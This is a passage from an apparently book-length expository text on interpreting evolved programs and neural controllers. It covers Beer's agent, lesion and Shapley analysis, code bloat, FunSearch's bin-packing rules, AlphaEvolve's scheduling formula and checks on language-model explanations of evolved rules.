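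In this picture, objects that start on the left produce one bundle of curves and objects that start on the right produce another. The bundles cross each time the agent sweeps beneath the object. If the object is a circle, they cross three times and then merge on the midline, which means that the agent has stopped underneath. Curves can appear to meet in one picture while differing in a quantity it doesn't show, so Beer checked other combinations of quantities to make sure that the bundles really met.

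As objects get wider, the crossings happen earlier in the fall. The bundles then miss the place where they would have merged and move apart, so the agent avoids the object. With still wider objects, the bundles merge at the third crossing, which explains why the agent catches objects about 40 units wide. Beer reasoned that if the width kept increasing, the bundles should merge at the second crossing and then at the first. He predicted two more ranges of width in which the agent would catch objects it should have avoided, and found both.

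| Place where the bundles merge | Width of objects caught | How Beer learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth crossing | up to about 33 | selection had rewarded it |
| Third crossing | around 40 | he noticed it in the tests |
| Second crossing | about 48 to 54 | he predicted it, then found it |
| First crossing | about 59 and above | he predicted it, then found it |

The curves helped Beer answer a what-if question about objects wider than any the genetic algorithm had used to evolve the agent. But they did not show why the bundles wind round each other in this way. To find out, he examined separately how the object's position affects the agent's motion and how the agent's motion affects the object's position.

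He imagined holding an object still at each point in the agent's field of view, and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move. The resulting map shows where the agent would move towards the object, where it would move away, and a region near the middle where it would stop. A real object never stays still long enough for the agent to reach the speed on the map, so the agent's actual speed lags behind. Because of this lag, the agent approaches the object, overshoots, turns back and overshoots again, which produces the sweeping. When the interneurons had shorter time constants, the agent became much worse at telling circles from diamonds.

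An agent beneath a circle has slowed enough on its last sweep to stop in the middle region. The regions in which the agent moves away are larger for wider objects, so it moves away from a diamond before it can settle beneath it.

Beer then traced the map to the neurons. He calculated separate maps for four of the five interneurons and found that their sum closely resembled the map for the whole network. On the last sweep beneath a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and suppresses interneuron 9, which had been driving the movement. He predicted that cutting the connection between them at just that moment would make the agent slide past the circle and avoid it, and the simulation confirmed this.

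In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark praised the analysis as a concrete example of the understanding this approach can realistically offer. It answers what-if questions about unfamiliar objects, slower or faster neurons, and damage at a particular moment. However, Beer needed a long paper to explain 14 neurons in a single agent, and other agents that evolved on the same task may work differently. He and his colleagues had already compared many evolved circuits for walking, but not yet for this task.

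### Whether Beer's explanation relies on parts

Philosophers commonly hold that analyses of this kind explain by appealing to laws, a view Zednik finds in the work of Walmsley, Chemero and others. We can deduce where the moon will be next week from its present position and Newton's laws, without dividing the moon into parts. Similarly, a researcher might deduce what a coupled system will do from an equation for the whole system.

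The usual example is an experiment that readers can try at home. Most people can wag their two index fingers slowly in either of two patterns, with both pointing inwards and then outwards, or with both swinging the same way like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the wiper pattern breaks down and the fingers switch to the symmetrical one. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this with the equation

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

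where φ is the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles. It is 0 degrees in the symmetrical pattern and 180 degrees in the wiper pattern. The ratio b/a gets smaller as the fingers move faster.

Either pattern can continue if nothing disturbs it, since both sines are zero at 0 and 180 degrees. A small disturbance to the wiper pattern grows at a rate of a − 4b, so it shrinks if b/a is greater than one quarter and grows if b/a is smaller. The wiper pattern therefore disappears above a certain speed. The corresponding rate for the symmetrical pattern is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so that pattern survives at any speed.

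We can use this equation to answer what-if questions about speed without mentioning muscles or nerves. But the philosopher Carl Craver objects that such regularities summarise what happens without showing why it happens or when it would stop happening. A physiotherapist couldn't use the equation alone to work out how a patient with nerve damage in one hand would move.

Zednik accepts that the finger equation explains by appeal to a law, but argues that Beer's analysis is a mechanistic explanation, one that explains behaviour by a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. Fourteen of Beer's equations describe one part, the agent's network, and two describe the other, the environment. The maps show how the environment affects the network's behaviour, and the agent's path shows how that behaviour changes the environment. Beer also explains one of the parts by its own smaller parts,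 as biologists explain an organ by its cells. Zednik concludes that people can explain a strongly coupled system mechanistically if they have the mathematics to describe the coupling.

Zednik also uses the maps to predict the effects of changes. Enlarging the region in which the agent stops should make it catch more objects, and making the agent move faster should make it overshoot more often. Zednik inferred the effect of speed himself and did not run the simulation to check it.

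William Bechtel would object to counting the environment as a part, because he argued in 2009 that the mechanism for a mental phenomenon lies in the mind or brain, even though the surroundings may be necessary for it to work. Zednik replies, following Craver, that the phenomenon we want to explain determines what belongs to the mechanism. There would be no sweeping without the falling object, so an explanation of sweeping has to include the object.

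Beer divided the agent from its environment and then divided the network into neurons, so if Zednik is right, Beer's success does not show that people can explain a system without dividing it at all. The network was also more orderly than it might have been. Its interneurons suppress one another, so usually only one is active at a time, and their maps nearly add up to the map for the whole. If their effects had depended more on one another, adding the maps would have failed, just as adding the effects of two genes fails for the mopping robot that turns back over its own track.

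Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen could therefore reply that Beer understood the agent because he found some modularity and represented it correctly. But the divisions he found differed from those a programmer would have looked for. A programmer might have started with one part that measures width, another that chooses between catching and avoiding, and a third that moves the agent, but Beer could explain the behaviour without finding any of these.

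Zednik describes a milder example, a language network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word, or kind of word, in an English sentence. Elman's statistical analysis of the network's activity revealed operations such as telling singular from plural and subject from object. Each operation was spread across the network's middle layer rather than performed by a single unit, so an investigator who examined only the wiring could easily have missed it.

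Zednik leaves open whether Beer's methods would work for larger and more realistic systems. Beer's analysis depended heavily on finding three quantities that made the pattern visible. In a network of thousands of neurons, such quantities may not exist, or nobody may find them.

### Finding out what matters by disabling units

Beer cut the connection to interneuron 9 to test an explanation he already had. Someone who doesn't know how a network works can disable its units one at a time and see how much worse it performs. Disabling a unit this way is called a lesion, after the injuries that neurologists studied to learn about the brain.

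When Beer removed interneuron 10, the agent's score for avoiding diamonds fell only from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent. Its score for catching circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent, more than doubling its shortfall from a perfect score. Beer thought the effect small enough to leave this neuron out of the rest of his analysis.

Lesioning one unit at a time can mislead when another unit can stand in for it. For example, a hospital's lights stay on if either the mains or the emergency generator is working. An inspector who only switched off each in turn would conclude that neither is of any use, even though the lights would go out if both were off.

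*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov and colleagues, 2003) describes a method that disables several units of a network at once and assigns each unit the contribution that best predicts how the network will perform after multiple lesions. When tested on the networks of evolved agents, the method predicted performance significantly better than single lesions did.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, took the idea further with a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the partners. Here the partners are the units of a network and the proceeds are its performance. If v(S) is the score when only the units in set S are intact, and the network has n units, the contribution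 of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i, and |S| is the number of units in the set. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Suppose an investigator starts with all units disabled and switches them on one by one in a random order. Unit i's contribution is the amount by which the score rises when that unit comes on, averaged over all possible orders.

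For the hospital, let the score be 1 if the lights are on and 0 if they are off. The mains and the generator can come on in two orders. If the mains come on first, they raise the score from 0 to 1, but if the generator comes on first, the mains add nothing. The mains' average contribution is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the generator's is the same. The next table compares this with a bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys.

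| | Hospital: either is enough | Vault: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only one | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to each from single lesions | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Unlike the credits from single lesions, the Shapley values add up to the total score in both cases. But they are the same for the vault and the lights, even though losing one key keeps the vault shut and losing the generator leaves the lights on. To tell the cases apart, an investigator also needs the interaction, calculated as for epistasis: the score with both units, minus the scores with each unit alone, plus the score with neither. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, a later article by Keinan and colleagues, presents the method as a way to measure interactions as well as contributions.

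Because contributions are averages, they don't always predict the effect of a specific change. In the mopping robot with epistatic genes, gene B adds three tiles if it is switched on before gene A and removes eight if it is switched on after, so its Shapley value is −2.5. An owner who switched gene B off while gene A was on would gain eight tiles rather than 2.5. The owner could find the right answer in the scores for the four combinations of genes, but a larger system has far too many combinations to score.

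### The number of lesions

A network of n units has 2ⁿ possible sets of lesions, including the one that leaves every unit intact. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (2006), Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin studied agents with ten neurons, so they could test all 1,024 sets. They also wanted to know which of the 100 connections between these neurons mattered, but 100 connections have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of lesions. Testing them all would take about 40 million billion years at a million tests a second.

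They therefore estimated the connections' contributions from a small sample. One simple way to do this is to switch the connections on one at a time, in many random orders, and average the change in score each one produces. With 100 connections, 1,000 orders take about 100,000 tests. If scores range from 0 to 1, using 1,000 orders keeps the standard error of each contribution to at most about 0.03, however many connections the network has.

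A standard error of 0.03 may still be too large. If 100 connections share a total score of 1, each contributes 0.01 on average, so an error of that size could hide most of their contributions. The actual error is often much smaller, because switching on one connection usually changes little, but guaranteeing a standard error of about 0.003 would take 100 times as many tests. Sampling is therefore good at finding a few important units but worse at ranking many unimportant ones, and it can easily miss a rare combination that causes a disaster.

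### How widely an evolved network spreads its work

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues' agents lived in a grid world and had to eat food while avoiding poison. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps, from one to six depending on the experiment, and close its mouth on the last, so its neural network had to count the steps. Some networks had simple neurons, which respond only to their current inputs, and others had spiking neurons, which can also build up a signal over several steps.

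The researchers disabled a neuron by making it fire at random, but as often as it usually did. This destroyed the information in its signals without changing the amount of activity that the other neurons received. From the contributions c of the N neurons, they calculated how widely the network spread its work:

D = 1 − σ(c) / √((N − 1)/N²),

where σ(c) is the standard deviation of the contributions. D is 0 if a single neuron does everything and 1 if all contribute equally. In a network of ten neurons, it is about 0.33 if two neurons share the work equally and 0.67 if five do.

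Networks that had to count for longer spread the work more widely, and successful ones evolved less often. All of the first 30 runs with spiking neurons produced a successful agent when the wait was one step, but only 12 did when it was four. The correlation between the spread of work and average fitness was −0.8 for spiking networks and −0.9 for simple ones. However, each correlation is based on only six waiting periods, so it is weak evidence that harder tasks in general lead to networks that spread the work more widely.

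A network that spreads its work widely also need not be entangled. If ten cleaners each mop one room of an office, all contribute equally, and the effect of one staying home is easy to predict. The index D would be 1 both for the cleaners and for ten people holding up a tent that collapses if any of them lets go. D measures how many units matter, so an investigator has to look at interactions to find out how much the units depend on one another.

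Researchers have since applied the method to much larger networks that were trained rather than evolved. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used it on networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. They measured what each unit contributes to every part of the output, such as each pixel of an image, whereas the studies of evolved agents had measured its contribution to an overall score. This may be a smaller achievement than the number of parameters suggests, because an investigator can treat a large block of a network as a single unit. The results then show which blocks matter and which parts of the output they affect, but not how the parts within a block work together.

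### Tracing an evolved program's ancestry

Investigators can study an evolved program's history if the computer recorded the run. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, published in 2003 by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues, describes an experiment with Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional mistakes. Programs that perform certain logical operations on numbers receive more processing time, so they can copy themselves faster.

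The most difficult of these operations, called EQU, marks with a 1 each position where two binary numbers agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Programs that could perform EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the experimenters rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, and it never evolved. They concluded that EQU had evolved by building on simpler operations.

The experimenters used their records to trace one successful program back through all its ancestors. It was 111 steps from the original program, counting only those at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 had raised fitness, 48 had made no difference and 18 had lowered it. They also replaced each of the program's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU.

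These knockouts disable one instruction at a time, so they show which instructions the program cannot do without, but may miss instructions that can replace each other. Testing every pair would take another 1,770 knockouts, which is easy for a computer, but testing every combination would take more than a billion billion. The knockouts also show that 35 instructions, more than half the program, take part in a single operation, but someone would still have to work out what each one does.

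The ancestry can be used to answer a different kind of what-if question, about how the program would have turned out if its history had been different. One mutation sharply reduced the program's fitness, and the next produced EQU. When the experimenters undid the harmful mutation in the new program, EQU disappeared. Someone who saw only the finished program could have found out that it needed the mutated instruction, but not that the same instruction had been a serious handicap one step earlier.

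Such a history doesn't necessarily apply to other programs, even if they do the same thing. The populations in Avida evolved EQU by various routes, and none of the simpler operations was essential to all of them. Each Avida program also had only one parent, and therefore a single line of ancestors. Crossover gives each program two parents, so a program like Robby's can have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back. To find out where one of Robby's habits came from, an investigator would have to follow pieces of the genome through many of these ancestors, and the pieces would often have had different effects in different ancestors.

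## Whether evolved code can be understood by reading it

Someone who can understand an evolved program by reading it doesn't need lesions or records of its ancestors. Beer's agent was a list of connection strengths and time constants, and a person can learn very little from reading such a list. Genetic programming instead produces a formula or source code, built from the same operations that people use in their own programs. Many researchers in the field therefore recommend it to anyone who wants a model that people can understand.

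*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for understanding evolved code by reading it. It calls a model interpretable if a person can follow its decisions without aids, and explainable if a person needs charts, summaries or other help. A person can read an interpretable model itself, whereas an explanation added afterwards is usually an approximation and can misdescribe the model. For example, a bank may tell a customer that its model refused a loan because of low income, when the model would have accepted the same income at a different address.

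Evolution has some advantages for producing code that people can understand. The user chooses the components, so they can all be operations that people already understand. The fitness function can reward anything a computer can measure, including shortness. A single run can also return several formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, for the user to choose from.

Sometimes the results are as clear as anyone could wish. In the system that Pantridge and Spector (2020), in *Code Building Genetic Programming*, describe, the computer writes out each evolved program as ordinary Python. One task was to find the number of days between two dates. All 31 runs succeeded, and one of them produced this:

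```
abs(sub(dt1, dt2).days())
```

The program subtracts one date from the other, counts the days and drops any minus sign. A human programmer would write almost the same thing.

Other programs in the sample take more effort to understand. One keeps the members of a list that lie between a lower and an upper bound. A programmer would check that x is at least the lower bound and at most the upper one. The evolved program instead checks whether the statement "x is below the lower bound" is less than the statement "x is at most the upper bound". This works because Python treats false as 0 and true as 1, so the check succeeds only if the first statement is false and the second is true, which is the case when x lies within the bounds.

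Another program replaces negative numbers with zero. It gets the zero by turning the number 0.5724738469524758 into "true", reversing that to "false", and turning "false" into 0. Pantridge and Spector ran a simplification step on their programs, but it did not remove these extra steps. A patient programmer can still work out what all three programs do by reading them. However, each is only one line long, and Pantridge and Spector say that these tasks are not complex.

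### Koza's two-spirals formula

Koza's formula for telling two intertwined spirals apart is much harder to read. The full formula, printed in *Out of Control*, contains 179 functions, variables and constants. It divides y by itself in two places to get 1, and adds the same two constants in five places to get −0.285. It also takes sines of sines of sines and nests conditions inside other conditions, with nothing to indicate what any of them is for.

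A human program with 179 symbols would be quite short. But a programmer would probably have calculated −0.285 once, named it, and split the work into steps that a colleague could check one at a time. Reading the whole formula was not enough for Koza, who eventually found out how it worked by tracing its ancestors.

*Out of Control* adds that almost any high-school algebra student could describe the spirals in one elegant line. That line would probably use each point's angle and distance from the centre, which make spirals simple to describe. The evolved formula can use only x, y, constants, arithmetic, sines and conditions. The length of the shortest possible solution therefore depends partly on the components the user supplies, as it did for Wolfram's automata.

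### Why evolved programs grow

Koza's formula is not unusual. In long runs of genetic programming, programs tend to keep growing after they have stopped improving. Researchers call this bloat or code growth. Much of the added code has no effect on the output and is known as ineffective code, or introns. In x·x + (x + 1) + 0·(x − 2), for instance, replacing x − 2 with a branch a thousand symbols long would not change the output.

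*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several explanations for code growth. One is that there are far more long ways than short ways to write a program that does a particular thing. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly keeps programs that do as well as their parents, and most of the available ones are longer.

Another explanation is that ineffective code protects a program's descendants from damage. Suppose two programs have the same 20 effective symbols, but one also has 80 ineffective symbols. If crossover replaces a randomly chosen symbol and everything below it in the program tree, it always changes effective code in the short program. In the long one, it replaces only ineffective code about 80 per cent of the time, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Most changes to a good program make it worse, so the long program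 has more offspring that are as good as itself, but the same protection also makes it harder to improve.

Ineffective code wastes a reader's time because nothing marks it as ineffective. The reader has to analyze a branch to discover that it does nothing.

### Parsimony pressure

The simplest remedy is to make size part of the score. Under parsimony pressure, the computer ranks programs by

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size,

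where the constant c sets how much fitness a program must gain to justify each additional symbol. Suppose one program scores 90 with 10 symbols and another scores 92 with 60. If c is 0.01, their adjusted scores are 89.9 and 91.4, so the longer program wins. If c is 0.1, they are 89 and 86, and the shorter one wins. The two tie when c is 0.04, because the longer program uses 50 more symbols to gain two points.

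Nobody can say in general which value of c is right, and a value that works late in a run may do harm early. Nearly all programs in the first generation are poor, so differences in size can outweigh differences in fitness. With c at 0.1, a single symbol that scores 10 beats a 30-symbol program that scores 12, even if the longer program contains a branch that would later have been useful. According to *Out of Control*, Koza found that rewarding parsimony from the start of a run produced simple but mediocre solutions. He had some evidence that it worked better to evolve a working program first and then shorten it.

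Koza also thought people overrated parsimony, which he called a mere "human esthetic". He pointed out that nature isn't particularly parsimonious either. David Stork had analysed the nerve circuit that makes a crayfish flip backwards to escape. The circuit works, but it contains loops that a human designer would have removed.

This is a fair reply to someone who merely finds evolved formulas ugly. A computer can evaluate 179 symbols as accurately as 20, so a user who only wants to sort points on spirals loses only a little computing time. But Koza doesn't account for people who have to change the program. An engineer who wants a longer formula to handle a third spiral has more places to look and more interactions to check.

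### Removing code that has no effect

An engineer can also shorten the program after the evolutionary run has finished. Banzhaf and Bakurov treat the full evolved tree as the genotype and the part that affects the output as the phenotype, and they devised a method for extracting the phenotype from the genotype. The computer runs the program on the training examples and records the output of every branch. If a large branch and a small branch give the same outputs on every example, the computer replaces the large one with the small one. For example, it can replace x + x + x with 3·x, even if the two are in distant parts of the tree.

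They tried this on five sets of real data, including house prices and the strength of concrete, with 30 runs of 100 generations and no limit on the depth of the trees. Removing the ineffective code made programs two to three times shorter on average. Approximate simplification, in which the computer may swap branches whose outputs are merely similar, made them 10 to 20 times shorter.

Approximation, which gave the larger reduction, improved the average program in the population but made the best programs worse, and those are the ones people want to use. In one example, the rougher approximations reduced the best program to a single variable or constant, which Banzhaf and Bakurov concede is of little use. On their evidence, ineffective code makes up about half to two-thirds of an evolved program. The best programs need most of the remaining code, and a reader still has to make sense of it.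 Banzhaf and Bakurov measured length and accuracy, but did not test whether people understood the shorter programs better.

Even the exact method compares branches only on the training examples. If x is 0 or 1 in every example, x·x and x give the same output, and the computer will replace one with the other. The simplified program then behaves differently from the original if x is ever 2. Someone who reads the simplified version could therefore be wrong about how the original would handle unfamiliar data.

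### Searching only among small programs

In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) recommend that researchers search for small programs from the start. They cite SRBench, a large comparison of methods for finding formulas in data, in which several methods produced formulas averaging more than 100 components. In their experience, formulas of that size are already too large to interpret. Removing ineffective code may not be enough, because a formula with 300 components would still have 100 to 150 if simplification made it two to three times shorter.

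They argue that evolving small programs requires different methods of variation as well as a penalty on size. Ordinary crossover swaps whole branches, which may be most of a small program, so it tends either to destroy the program or to make it grow. Their method, GP-GOMEA, identifies components that work well together and passes them on as a unit. It achieved some of the best compromises between accuracy and simplicity on the SRBench benchmark.

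Virgolin and colleagues base their limit of about 100 components on experience rather than an experiment with readers, and they regard size as a crude measure of how understandable a formula is. When they developed tools for hospitals, they needed several meetings to find out what the users needed. They therefore call for studies in which people try to use the formulas.

In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Zachary Fry, Bryan Landau and Westley Weimer asked more than 150 participants questions about 40 patches for 32 real faults. A patch is a small change that repairs a fault in an existing program. People had written some of the patches, and a computer had generated the others. The questions tested whether participants could follow what the code would do, which is a better test than asking whether it looks clear. The machine-generated patches were slightly harder to maintain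 than the human ones. When the researchers added automatically generated documentation describing what each machine patch changed, the machine patches became easier to maintain than the human ones.

This is encouraging, but a patch sits inside a program that people wrote and organised, so participants could use the names and structure of the surrounding code to understand the patch. Koza's spiral formula has no such code around it.

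### FunSearch and code written by language models

LLM-guided evolution may produce more readable code because language models learn from code that people wrote and tend to use meaningful names, familiar patterns and comments. The best-known claim of this sort is about FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). A person writes the skeleton of a program and a way of scoring its results, and FunSearch evolves only the most important function.

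Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that the programs FunSearch produces tend to be interpretable, and more so than raw solutions. This comparison makes sense for some mathematical problems. If the answer is a collection of several hundred points, a list of them reveals little, but a short program that generates them may reveal a pattern. The researchers also conjectured that FunSearch favours short programs. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, notes that this conjecture has yet to be assessed.

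Reading the evolved programs was useful in at least one case. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising results, includes one from a member of the FunSearch team. He recalls that the programs revealed symmetries, which the team understood well enough to use in improving the search. But this is an inventor's account of his own system, and we can't infer from it how often the programs are so helpful.

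### A rule that people could simplify

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) closely examined two of FunSearch's best-known programs. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, BestFit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

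FunSearch evolved a rule called c12 for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It gives every bin a priority that depends on how much space would be left after adding the item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority. The code is a list of 11 cases, which come down to this:

| Space left after adding the item | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
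| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and would have at least 50 units left after receiving any item, so some bin always has a priority of at least 0.99. The rule therefore never chooses a bin that would have 8 to 21 units left. Herrmann and Pallez point out that one can delete five of the 11 cases without changing the rule's behavior, so even code written by a language model can contain ineffective code.

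The simple rule that remains puts an item in a bin it would nearly fill, if there is one, and otherwise in a bin with plenty of room. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several of their programs used nearly full bins only for very tight fits. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a smoother version of the rule by hand, which used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8 per cent of tests and never differed by more than one bin.

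They also worked out why c12 should do well. No item is smaller than 20 units, so if a bin has only 10 units left, that space is wasted. Suppose a bin has 60 units left and an item of 50 arrives. BestFit may put it there, whereas c12 keeps the space for an item of 53 to 60 units. About one item in ten is that size, so waiting makes sense if many more items are coming, but not if only three are. As expected, c12 used 2 per cent fewer bins than BestFit on average in tests on lists of 500 items, but it did worse when there were fewer than about 90 items.

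### A rule that the code did not explain

FunSearch evolved another rule, c14, for bins that hold 100 units and items whose sizes cluster around 40. Its code is much shorter than c12's. If b is the space left in a bin before adding the item, c is the capacity of a bin and s is the size of the item, it works as follows:

1. Give each bin that has room the score (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. Reverse the sign of the score unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
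3. Subtract from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.
4. Put the item into the bin with the highest score.

Each step is simple arithmetic. After the second step, the rule is still clear. It uses a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one, and otherwise opens a new bin. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to this point. The third step makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour, even though neighbouring bins have no connection in the packing problem.

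Suppose an item of 50 units arrives when there are two partly filled bins, with 60 and 80 units of space left. The following table gives the final scores for both possible orders of these bins in the list, with an empty bin after them.

| Order in the list | Bin with 60 left | Bin with 80 left | Empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, empty | −22.9 | −10.6 | 29.4 | open the empty bin |
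| 60, 80, empty | −33.5 | 22.9 | 6.5 | use the bin with 80 left |

The bins and the item are the same in both cases, but the rule makes different choices. Anyone can calculate this from the code, but the combined effect of such choices over thousands of items is much harder to see by reading it.

Herrmann and Pallez therefore stopped reading the code and began to experiment. They compared c14's choice for each item with that of WorstFit, a rule that puts each item into the emptiest bin already in use. The two rules often agreed. When they disagreed, WorstFit would usually have left less than about 20 units of space in a bin, and c14 opened a new bin instead. c14 thus seemed to follow roughly the same principle as c12, which is to avoid leaving gaps too small to be useful. But the number 20 does not appear in c14's code, and this description fits its behaviour only approximately. Herrmann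 and Pallez compare their work to studying a black box, for which having the source code would have made no difference.

### A simpler rule with two numbers

From these results, Herrmann and Pallez built a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If adding the item would leave no more than a units in some bin, the rule picks the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it picks a bin that would have at least about b units left, or opens a new bin if there is none. To choose among the roomier bins, they tried several familiar rules, including WorstFit and FirstFit, which takes the first suitable bin in the list.

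On the items for which FunSearch had evolved c12, the best version of the two-number rule set a to 5 and b to 24, and used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than c12 on average. On the items for c14, it set a to 1 and b to 21, and used 0.12 per cent fewer bins than c14. Finding suitable values took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needs up to millions of requests to a language model. The rule was also easier to adapt to other distributions of item sizes.

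The advantage over c14 is tiny, and Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each kind of list. Their result matters more because it implies that c14 is needlessly obscure. Zhou and colleagues distinguish complex problems, which no simple model can handle well, from simple problems for which someone has found a needlessly complex model. c14 fits the second case, since a rule that fits into two sentences does the same job slightly better. Nobody has shown that every obscure evolved program has a simple replacement.

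FunSearch deserves some of the credit for the simpler rule. Herrmann and Pallez began with its programs, and they concede that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. However, they found no earlier work on bin packing with these kinds of items, so they doubt that anyone had tried very hard to beat BestFit on them. They also found no later research that built on the ideas in FunSearch's bin-packing programs, although 744 papers had cited the FunSearch article by October 2025.

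### Readable and understandable

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that code can be readable without being interpretable. A program is readable if a person can follow what each line does. To be interpretable, it must also let people understand why it behaves as it does and learn something they can use elsewhere. Herrmann and Pallez cite Been Kim and colleagues, who define a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". This definition is close to the idea of understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions.

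A recipe illustrates the difference. A cook can know exactly how much vinegar a bread recipe calls for and when to add it. But unless the cook also knows what the vinegar does, they can't tell whether lemon juice would work as well or whether they can safely leave the vinegar out.

Herrmann and Pallez apply the distinction strictly. They ask whether someone reading the code could have predicted that the rule would do better than BestFit, and answer that for c14 nobody could. Many rules written by people would also fail this test. BestFit can be stated in one sentence, but researchers had to prove theorems to find out how much space it wastes on random items, and one well-known paper from 1984 is titled *Some Unexpected Expected Behavior Results for Bin Packing*. A rule's performance depends on the items as well as the code, so reading the code alone isn't enough to predict it.

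But c14 also fails an easier test, which is whether someone who knows the rule can predict at a glance what it will do. Someone who knows BestFit can say where the next item will go, and what would change if a bin were a little fuller. With c14, they have to calculate the score of every bin with room for the item, and the answer may change if the bins are listed in a different order. Robby presents the same difficulty, since anyone can look up its individual genes but the effects of changing them are hard to foresee.

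### Why Google deployed an evolved scheduling rule

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, extends FunSearch's approach to larger programs. It evolved a rule that Google's Borg system uses to choose which machine runs each computing job. According to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a computer tested candidate rules in a simulator built from records of past work, and Google deployed the winner across all its data centres. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

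Google DeepMind said that it had preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning, which would have been a neural network, partly because the code was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The published rule is indeed short. If p is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(p + m + m/p + p/m).

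Borg ranks machines with higher scores first. The sum m/p + p/m is smallest when p and m are equal, so a machine scores higher if the job would use up its processing power and memory at the same rate. This avoids leaving plenty of memory unusable on a machine with no processing power left. The terms p and m give higher scores to machines with more free capacity. For example, a job that would take half of both resources gives a score of −3, while one that would take a tenth of the processing power and four-fifths of the memory gives about −9.

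An engineer can learn this by reading the formula, and can also see that a job requesting no memory would make it divide by zero. But the engineer cannot tell from the formula that the rule would save 0.7 per cent, because that figure depends on the jobs Google runs, just as the success of c12 depends on the sizes of the items.

*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, nevertheless calls AlphaEvolve's scheduling results black-box improvements. That description seems too harsh for this formula. It better fits AlphaEvolve's faster method for multiplying matrices, which consists of a large set of numerical coefficients. *ResearchEVO* says that no human can explain why those coefficients are optimal. AlphaEvolve can thus produce both a rule that people can quickly understand and a result that they can only check.

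### Whether anyone checks explanations by language models

If people find an evolved program hard to read, they can ask a language model to explain it. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) describes a factory scheduling system that does this. Genetic programming evolves the rules that choose a machine for each operation and decide which job a free machine should take next. ChatGPT helps write the initial rules and later describes evolved rules in plain English. Xu and colleagues say this improves transparency and trust.

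Such a description helps only if it is correct. Xu and colleagues planned to check whether the explanations were faithful to the rules, but they report no results from this check. Their paper includes a sample of ChatGPT's output, which readers can compare with the formulas.

ChatGPT describes one of the formulas as using transport times and slack, which is the spare time a job has before it is due. The formula contains transport time, processing times, queue length and several other quantities, but not slack or the due date. A manager who believed the description would wrongly expect the rule to hurry jobs that were running late.

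According to ChatGPT, another rule balances waiting time, job weight and remaining work. Its explanation omits that the rule multiplies something by the queue length minus itself in two places. The result is always zero, so both products could be replaced with zero to simplify the rule.

Another bin-packing rule, which Herrmann and Pallez took from a system called Evolution of Heuristics, contains a similar mistake. According to a comment in the code, one line penalises large bins, but the line gives a higher score to bins with a lot of room, and the item goes to the bin with the highest score. These few examples can't show how often language models get such explanations wrong. But each error is in a published paper, where most readers would take it for a helpful note.

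Many of these claims are easy to test because they predict what a rule will do when its inputs change. To test the claim that a rule uses slack, for example, one can change the slack of one job, leave everything else the same, and see whether the job's priority changes. A more thorough test is to give people the explanation without the formula, ask them to predict which job the rule will choose in situations they have not seen, and compare their predictions with the rule's choices.

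## Trusting evolved programs on the strength of tests and proofs

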